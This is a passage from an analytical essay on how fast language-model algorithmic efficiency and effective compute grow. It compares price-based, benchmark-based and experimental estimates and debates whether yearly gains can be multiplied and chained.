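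Scher and his critic ended up with similar views, and both think 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress. The critic forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP for the DeepSeek comparison, a reduction of about 13× in a year, though he expected that reduction to overstate true catch-up progress.

### What falling prices can show

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices in *The Price of Progress*, so they didn't need estimates of training compute. They took price lists for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and multiplied the prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gives the cost of running the whole test, which is a fairer comparison than the price per token because reasoning models use many more tokens. For GPQA Diamond, the science test, they had 138 prices for 93 models.

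They then fitted this equation:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

Performance is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and β₂ measures how quickly cost falls at a fixed performance. The main analysis excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. Among the remaining models, cost fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

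To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at models that anyone can download. Many companies can offer these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Their costs fell 4.6× a year on the science test and 4.7× on mathematics. Hardware costs for the same performance fall by about 30% a year, so each dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing. Dividing by 1.43 leaves 3.2× and 3.3×, which is where the paper gets its figure of around 3×.

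That figure depends on selecting the cheapest models at each level of performance. Across all downloadable models, the adjusted rate of decline was 1.9× a year on mathematics and 0.85× on the science test, meaning that costs rose on the science test. The researchers suggest that many developers had other priorities, such as speed. The rate also varies with difficulty. Before adjustment, costs fell 31× a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7× in the lowest.

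Even in theory, this rate need not match the 3× from text-prediction loss. If developers enlarge a model and its training data in proportion, the cost of running the model rises with its size, and the training compute rises with the square of its size. A model that is 3.2 times cheaper to run would then take about 10 times less compute to train (own calculation). In practice, developers often make small models cheap to run by training them on extra data, which uses more training compute. The reduction in training compute could therefore be well below 10×, and it can't be determined from price data alone.

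The price data help with the question of reasoning models because they show that part of the recent progress on some benchmarks came from spending more on each answer. Among the same selected models, performance on the science test improved about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. The difference was much smaller on mathematics.

### Lifland's combined estimate

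Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on the timelines behind the *AI 2027* scenario, surveyed the evidence in May 2025. He wanted to estimate the contribution of better methods to the most advanced models, so he tried to exclude distillation.

His evidence includes several comparisons between pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, outperformed it on MMLU and other tests with about a sixth of the training compute, which implies that compute requirements fell at least 2.8× a year. Comparing GPT-4 with Qwen2-72B gave about 30× a year, but over only seven months. Within the Qwen family, compute requirements fell 3× to 10× a year on tests of general and scientific knowledge, and more than 10× on mathematics and coding. When Lifland instead compared Qwen models with similar compute, the improvement was worth about 4× a year in extra compute.

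Lifland combined these into a rough estimate of 4× a year, mostly for general abilities. He then raised it to 6.3× because some methods bring larger gains at larger scales, which most of his evidence doesn't capture. This adjustment increases the logarithm of the growth factor by a third (4^(4/3) ≈ 6.3), though he was highly uncertain about how large it should be. He estimated that training compute grows 4.5× a year, so algorithms supply 55% of the total growth on a log scale.

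His two inputs multiply to 28× a year, or 18× without the adjustment for scale. He also expected compute growth to slow to 1.55× a year between 2028 and 2031. With software progress of 6.3×, the total would then be just under 10×, which is within the usual range. However, he expected software progress to slow as well when AI companies hire fewer new researchers.

### Totals that include post-training

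Estimates published in 2026 haven't converged on the higher figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Epoch AI essay's guess is 10×. In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. He relied mainly on the price-based estimate from Gundlach and colleagues because he needed the efficiency of running models rather than training them. The other three estimates measure training efficiency. They include the 2024 study of loss but not Scher's results or the Rosetta Stone paper, so his lower figure doesn't test those newer estimates.

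The table combines the main estimates with the 5× yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier training compute, except for Lifland's estimate, which uses his own figure. All the totals are calculated from these numbers.

| Source | Algorithmic progress | Training compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta Stone paper | 6× (1–50×) | 5× | 30× (5–250×) |
| Scher, median | 16× | 5× | 80× |
| Scher, weighted average | 57× | 5× | 285× |
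| Scher, forecast | 20× (2–200×) | 5× | 100× (10–1,000×) |
| Lifland | 6.3× | 4.5× | 28× |

The 6× in the first row covers software alone, so it isn't comparable to the 6× at the bottom of the usual 6× to 12× range for effective compute. With compute growing 4× or 5× a year, it implies that effective compute grows 24× to 30× a year, at least twice Ord's figure.

Leaving post-training out of the compute figures affects these totals less than it affects the algorithmic estimates, because the understated compute and the overstated efficiency offset each other.

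The capability scale provides a rough check on the totals. If k is 0.168, effective compute has to grow by e^(0.55 / 0.168), or 26× a year, to raise the best models' capability by the observed 0.55 units a year. This is close to the 30× in the table, but the two aren't independent, since both use the same scores and the same k. The check is more useful for the other totals. Growth of 285× a year would raise capability by 0.95 units a year, far above the measured range of 0.45 to 0.67. Even the low k from LLaMA 3.1 would give 0.68, just above it. Scher's weighted average, which he didn't present as an estimate of progress at the frontier, is therefore a poor one.

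With the average k, Ord's 12× would raise capability by 0.42 units a year, slightly below the measured range. Using the k from LLaMA 2 gives 0.50, which is within the range. The benchmark evidence therefore suggests a total above 12× but doesn't rule out 12×.

Timing could explain much of the difference. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend on their scale to change once, the best fit put the change around April 2024. Capability rose 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after. With the average k, those rates correspond to effective-compute growth of about 8× and 60× a year (own calculation). The 8× figure falls within the usual 6× to 12× range, which rests mostly on data from before 2024. The break is uncertain, because in simulations the same test wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The 60× figure also includes any gains reasoning models made by using more compute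 on each answer.

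## Whether compute growth and algorithmic progress can be multiplied

Every total so far multiplies growth in training compute by algorithmic progress. The product can describe the past correctly even if one factor drives the other, as long as both are measured over the same years. Forecasts also assume that methods will keep improving at the same rate if compute growth slows, and that each year's gain will still apply once the next year's is added. Recent experiments cast doubt on the first assumption, and researchers disagree about the second.

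### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small language models with old and new methods on the same web text. They mainly compared the transformer with the LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard in language modelling before 2017. The largest model had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, so that the LSTM wouldn't do worse merely because the settings suited the transformer.

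For each design they fitted the equation

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It came to 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage widens with scale. To bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To bring it down to 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017, the researchers put the gap at about 77×.

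Later changes to the transformer mattered much less. The researchers built a "retro" transformer by reverting four components to older versions, and its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's. At small scale, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. Yet when the researchers tested the four changes one at a time, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55×. With the switch from the LSTM included, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. The researchers suspect that an old component performs worse in a modern model than in the model it was designed for, which exaggerates the value of replacing it.

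The other gain that grows with scale came from the Chinchilla correction to the balance of model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this gain had reached 3.7× by 2023. They assume that developers had previously followed OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws exactly, which is unclear for many models. Ho and colleagues found a gain of only 1.6× for PaLM, although PaLM was larger than the models the 3.7× estimate describes.

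The table shows their estimate of the total gain over the LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical scale of notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Size | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Most of the 2.6× comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The researchers took that figure from earlier studies instead of measuring it.

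An algorithmic gain of 3,360× since 2012 is 2.1× a year, so effective compute grows 8.4× a year if compute grows 4× a year. (The 2.23× that Epoch AI quotes comes from an earlier version of the paper.) Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000× is 6.5 times larger than the 3,360× gain. The difference could reflect better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small improvements that the experiments didn't cover. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only about 20×, less than the 32× expected from Moore's law over ten years.

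These totals depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale of interest, and that the scale dependence might change between those scales. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the 3,360× would become between 485× and 35,860×. That range is equivalent to 1.75× to 2.6× a year, which would put total effective-compute growth at 7× to 10× a year (own calculation). The researchers also say that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, because few people have tried to scale them up. Several earlier studies found that changing the design or optimiser barely affects scaling exponents, though one on speech recognition also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs.

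Gains that grow with scale may be more common than the paper assumes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models rises with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Reinforcement learning may also work better on larger models, since a model must sometimes succeed before a developer can reward it, but no one has measured how that gain changes with compute. Other gains may shrink with scale. Forethought cites evidence that filtering training data helps small runs but not large ones.

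### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose developers switch to a new method and invent nothing afterwards. The method starts out 10 times as efficient as the old one, and its advantage doubles whenever training compute quadruples.

| Year | Training compute | Advantage over the old method | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10× | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 20× | 80 |
| 2 | 16 | 40× | 640 |
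| 3 | 64 | 80× | 5,120 |

An analyst using the old method as the reference measures algorithmic progress of 2× a year and effective-compute growth of 8× a year. Both figures are correct, even though the method in use hasn't changed since year 0. With the new method as the reference, algorithmic progress is zero and effective compute grows 4× a year. The choice of reference therefore affects the growth rate of effective compute as well as its level. This can't happen when every gain is the same at all scales.

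A forecast that holds algorithmic progress at 2× a year will overstate effective-compute growth if compute growth slows. If compute growth slows to 1.4× a year, for example, the algorithmic advantage grows by only √1.4, or 1.18×, so effective compute grows 1.7× a year instead of the predicted 2.8×.

Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result with their own estimates. They imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in scale, with training compute growing 4.1× a year. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant 2×. Multiplying 4.1 by 1.63 gives effective-compute growth of 6.7× a year (own calculation). A total near the bottom of the usual range could therefore come from scaling up a single design, with no new methods.

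Forethought used the earlier version of the paper to estimate how much algorithmic progress would remain at a fixed scale. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400-fold when compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold when compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens the efficiency doubling time from about 7 months to 13, which reduces the growth rate from 3.3× a year to 1.9×. Almost all of the remaining growth comes from the one-time switch to the transformer.

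Even so, future progress at a fixed scale might not be slow. Forethought also suggests that each new level of compute may make new useful methods available, and that methods with large advantages are easier to notice. If so, developers who stopped scaling today might still have many methods left to discover, and past rates would be a poor guide to whether their progress would be fast or slow.

### Whether yearly gains can be chained

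Vladimir Nesov, who made the projection of training clusters discussed earlier, has a different objection. He argues that most algorithmic gains apply only to the systems of their time. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, it doesn't end up with a thousand times as much fruit. Better chips remain useful for later generations of models, but a data-selection method that helps a small model may be useless for a larger one that needs all the data it can get. Post-training data that lifts weak models on an old benchmark may likewise add little to what the best models can do now.

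Multiplying yearly gains can greatly overstate total progress if part of each gain doesn't last. Suppose each year's 3× gain is a lasting 1.5× gain multiplied by a 2× gain that helps only that year's models. Each year-to-year comparison would give 3×, and five of them would multiply to 243×. But year five's methods would be only about 15 times (1.5⁵ × 2) as efficient as year zero's.

As evidence, Nesov cites an experiment that compared an original transformer with an improved one trained on the same data. About six years of improvements produced a total gain of roughly 5×, or 1.3× a year, though the comparison left out mixture-of-experts models. He also mentions an apparent 2× gain that vanished once the researchers lowered the learning rate at the end of training, as developers normally do. Analysts who compare models before that step can count gains that a finished model wouldn't have.

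Another participant in the same discussion accepted the point in principle but doubted its importance, because most well-known improvements still help at larger scales, including the transformer, the Chinchilla correction and probably reinforcement learning for reasoning. The participant also cited the direct comparisons in Ho and colleagues' preprint as proof that gains can compound for at least three years. Two of those comparisons showed gains near 4× a year.

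Nesov replied that those comparisons measure catch-up progress and provide little information about the frontier. He also doubts that a multiplier covering 2014 to 2025 means much, because the methods of 2014 couldn't produce anything comparable to a current model. He accepts that researchers can compare different versions of the transformer directly.

The MIT experiments partly support him, since the four later changes produced a smaller gain together than their separate gains implied. But those changes still helped when combined, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale instead of disappearing. The objection is strongest for data and post-training, where nobody has published a comparable test. It also applies more to long forecasts than to Ord's 12×, a yearly rate that he doesn't project forward.

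### What "algorithmic progress" includes

Whether a gain lasts depends partly on what kind of gain it is. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes divides algorithmic progress into five kinds:

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimiser | The transformer, then probably less than 10× since 2018 |
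| Longer inputs | Versions of the transformer that need less memory | Very important, but he can't put a number on it |
| Engineering for particular hardware | Faster code, lower-precision numbers | Perhaps 3× to 20× for a given setup, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written, filtered or AI-generated text | Important, but he can't say how much |
| New abilities | Reasoning, images, use of tools | Not really a gain in efficiency |

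Only the first row resembles researchers steadily finding better algorithms, and Byrnes's estimate for it is about 1.3× a year. With compute growing 4× a year, that would give a total of 5.3×, excluding gains from data.

The engineering row doesn't belong in the product, because training compute already includes gains in utilisation. These gains also can't compound for long, since chips can't run at more than 100% of their capacity. Gains from new number formats could be double-counted too. If a company buys chips that run faster at lower precision, and its engineers make training work at that precision, the hardware figures already include the extra speed.

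Byrnes uses this to question Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year. Over seven years, that rate would multiply efficiency 16,000-fold, which he finds implausible for transformers that have changed so little. Some readers suggested that Amodei meant only the recent rate. Byrnes doubts it, but notes that Amodei knows far more than he does about training language models.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. The learning algorithm and data would then together contribute 40× over seven years, or 1.7× a year. If compute grows 4× a year, effective compute would grow 6.8× a year (own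 calculation). Byrnes considers this split plausible but hasn't tested it. The comparison is also at GPT-2's scale, where gains that grow with compute would be small.

Several authors think most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever compute growth doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs ranging from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and datasets ranging from the 9 billion tokens available to people replicating GPT-2 in 2019 to a far larger, better filtered collection from 2025. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, but they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

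Gundlach and colleagues give a lower estimate of the gains from better data. They cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within 3× of one another in training efficiency, although its creators claimed a 10× gain for their own new dataset. Epoch AI thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale were both important, but isn't sure that either can explain the size of the estimated gains. Progress of 10× a year would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains that depend on scale.

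If data is the main source of algorithmic progress, future growth in the algorithmic factor depends on what data developers can buy and generate, as well as on research.

### When research itself needs compute

Compute can affect algorithmic progress even if every method works equally well at all scales, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a forecast on this assumption. They start with two equations:

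Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is a model's METR time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of the methods, so effective compute is A × C. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. In the second equation, which comes from the economics of innovation, more experiments speed up progress by an amount that depends on λ, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find.

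If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to it:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

with both growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Training and experimental compute have both grown roughly exponentially, and so have time horizons. The authors conclude that horizons grow in proportion to compute. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, so does that of the time horizon.

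Their model predicts that, for models with the same methods, time horizon plotted against training compute will form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, mostly by inferring time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained with an inefficient balance of parameters and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

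This supports the first equation but provides little evidence about the second, because methods don't change within a family. The authors acknowledge that other models would fit the results just as well and that two families aren't decisive evidence. They also found some levelling off at the largest scales.

The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing the growth of time horizons by the slope gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of training compute leaves 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9× to 37×. Unlike Ho and colleagues' 3×, this figure includes post-training. Whitfill and colleagues see the two estimates as agreeing, but an interval this wide would include most plausible estimates. In separate work, Whitfill criticised Ho and colleagues' method for assuming that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. According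 to Epoch AI, his argument implies that progress could be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then falls below it. An AI system that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for longer tasks because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. When the researchers allowed for the levelling off, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

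The same reasoning undermines the 4.2× scenario, in which compute growth falls to 1.4× a year and algorithmic progress stays at 3×. The totals below are calculated from the published inputs.

| Assumption about algorithms | Algorithmic progress | Total with compute at 1.4× |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the slowdown | 3× | 4.2× |
| Driven by compute and researchers | 1.5× | 2.1× |
| Driven by compute alone | 1.3× | 1.8× |
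| No new methods, only the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM | 1.1× | 1.6× |

The third row uses Ord's own inputs. If compute growth of 4× produced algorithmic progress of 3×, then λ/β is ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79, and compute growth of 1.4× produces progress of 1.4^0.79, or 1.3×. The second row uses figures from the paper's appendix, where researchers make up about two thirds of the input to research and compute makes up one third, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. Those figures give algorithmic progress of only 2.1× when compute grows 4×, so they imply a smaller fall than the table suggests.

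The fall in algorithmic progress would be gradual, since researchers would still be learning from earlier experiments. Companies could also protect progress for a time by moving chips from training to experiments. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could speed up research on a fixed supply of chips. If these systems could make much better use of each experiment, algorithmic progress might even rise as compute growth slowed.

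Recent progress is also hard to fit into the model, since time horizons started growing faster while compute growth did not. According to *METR Time Horizons*, two years of growth at the recent pace produces horizons about ten times as long as two years on the old trend. It takes this as a sign that capabilities depend less on compute than people thought, because companies can find new approaches, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, that need only a fraction of the compute. But it expects slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute.

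With a slope of 0.45, effective compute would have to grow about 160× a year for horizons to grow 10× a year (own calculation), which is more than most of the benchmark-based totals. It's more likely that a slope estimated from models without long reasoning doesn't apply to models that have it.

### Better constants and longer answers

Multiplying compute growth by algorithmic progress works best if Ord is right that better algorithms lower only the constant in the scaling law. An analyst could then treat a gain in efficiency as extra compute, whatever the size of the model, although Ord means his point as a criticism.

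The MIT experiments suggest that Ord is largely right about the transformer's later refinements but not about the transformer itself. With the fitted exponents, halving the avoidable loss takes about 31,000 times the compute for an LSTM, 2,400 times for the retro transformer and 1,700 times for a modern transformer (own calculation). The transformer therefore improved how quality scales with compute, while the four later changes mostly lowered the constant. Even so, the returns to compute are still poor enough to support Ord's wider argument.

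The product also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer, which has risen sharply with reasoning models. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) tries to separate how much reinforcement learning improves answers of the same length from how much it helps a model benefit from much longer ones. He compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at different lengths, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was the starting point for Sonnet 3.7.

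For each benchmark, Ord draws a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths. He uses the line to estimate what the newer model would have scored with answers as short as the older model's. He attributes the difference between this estimate and the older model's score to training alone, and the rest of the newer model's gain to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
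|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Epoch AI attributed about half the gain to longer reasoning, but the newer model's answers were about twice as long as the older model's even with reasoning turned off. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length.

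His evidence covers only one pair of models, and it can't show what happens when developers scale up reinforcement learning further. The split also makes training look less important than it was, because the older model hadn't learned to make good use of such long answers.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) disputes the broader conclusion. A model uses more compute on a longer task, just as a person takes more time. He would count progress as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises relative to what a person would cost for the same task. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models that could do longer work at a similar fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His graphs illustrate the idea with invented data.

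According to measurements in a later Redwood Research post, current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks of the length they complete half the time, and that share hasn't risen as models have improved. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that harder tasks often need more steps, and that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast.

These replies weaken Ord's case that progress will soon become too expensive, but they don't overturn his benchmark results. The time a person needs to answer the questions on a mathematics test doesn't change, so a model that uses 30 times as many tokens on them costs more relative to a person. That increase counts as inference scaling under Greenblatt's own definition. On longer practical tasks, Greenblatt's explanation fits the cost data better. In both cases, an analyst who infers effective compute from the performance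 of reasoning models has to hold the cost of answering constant or subtract its contribution.
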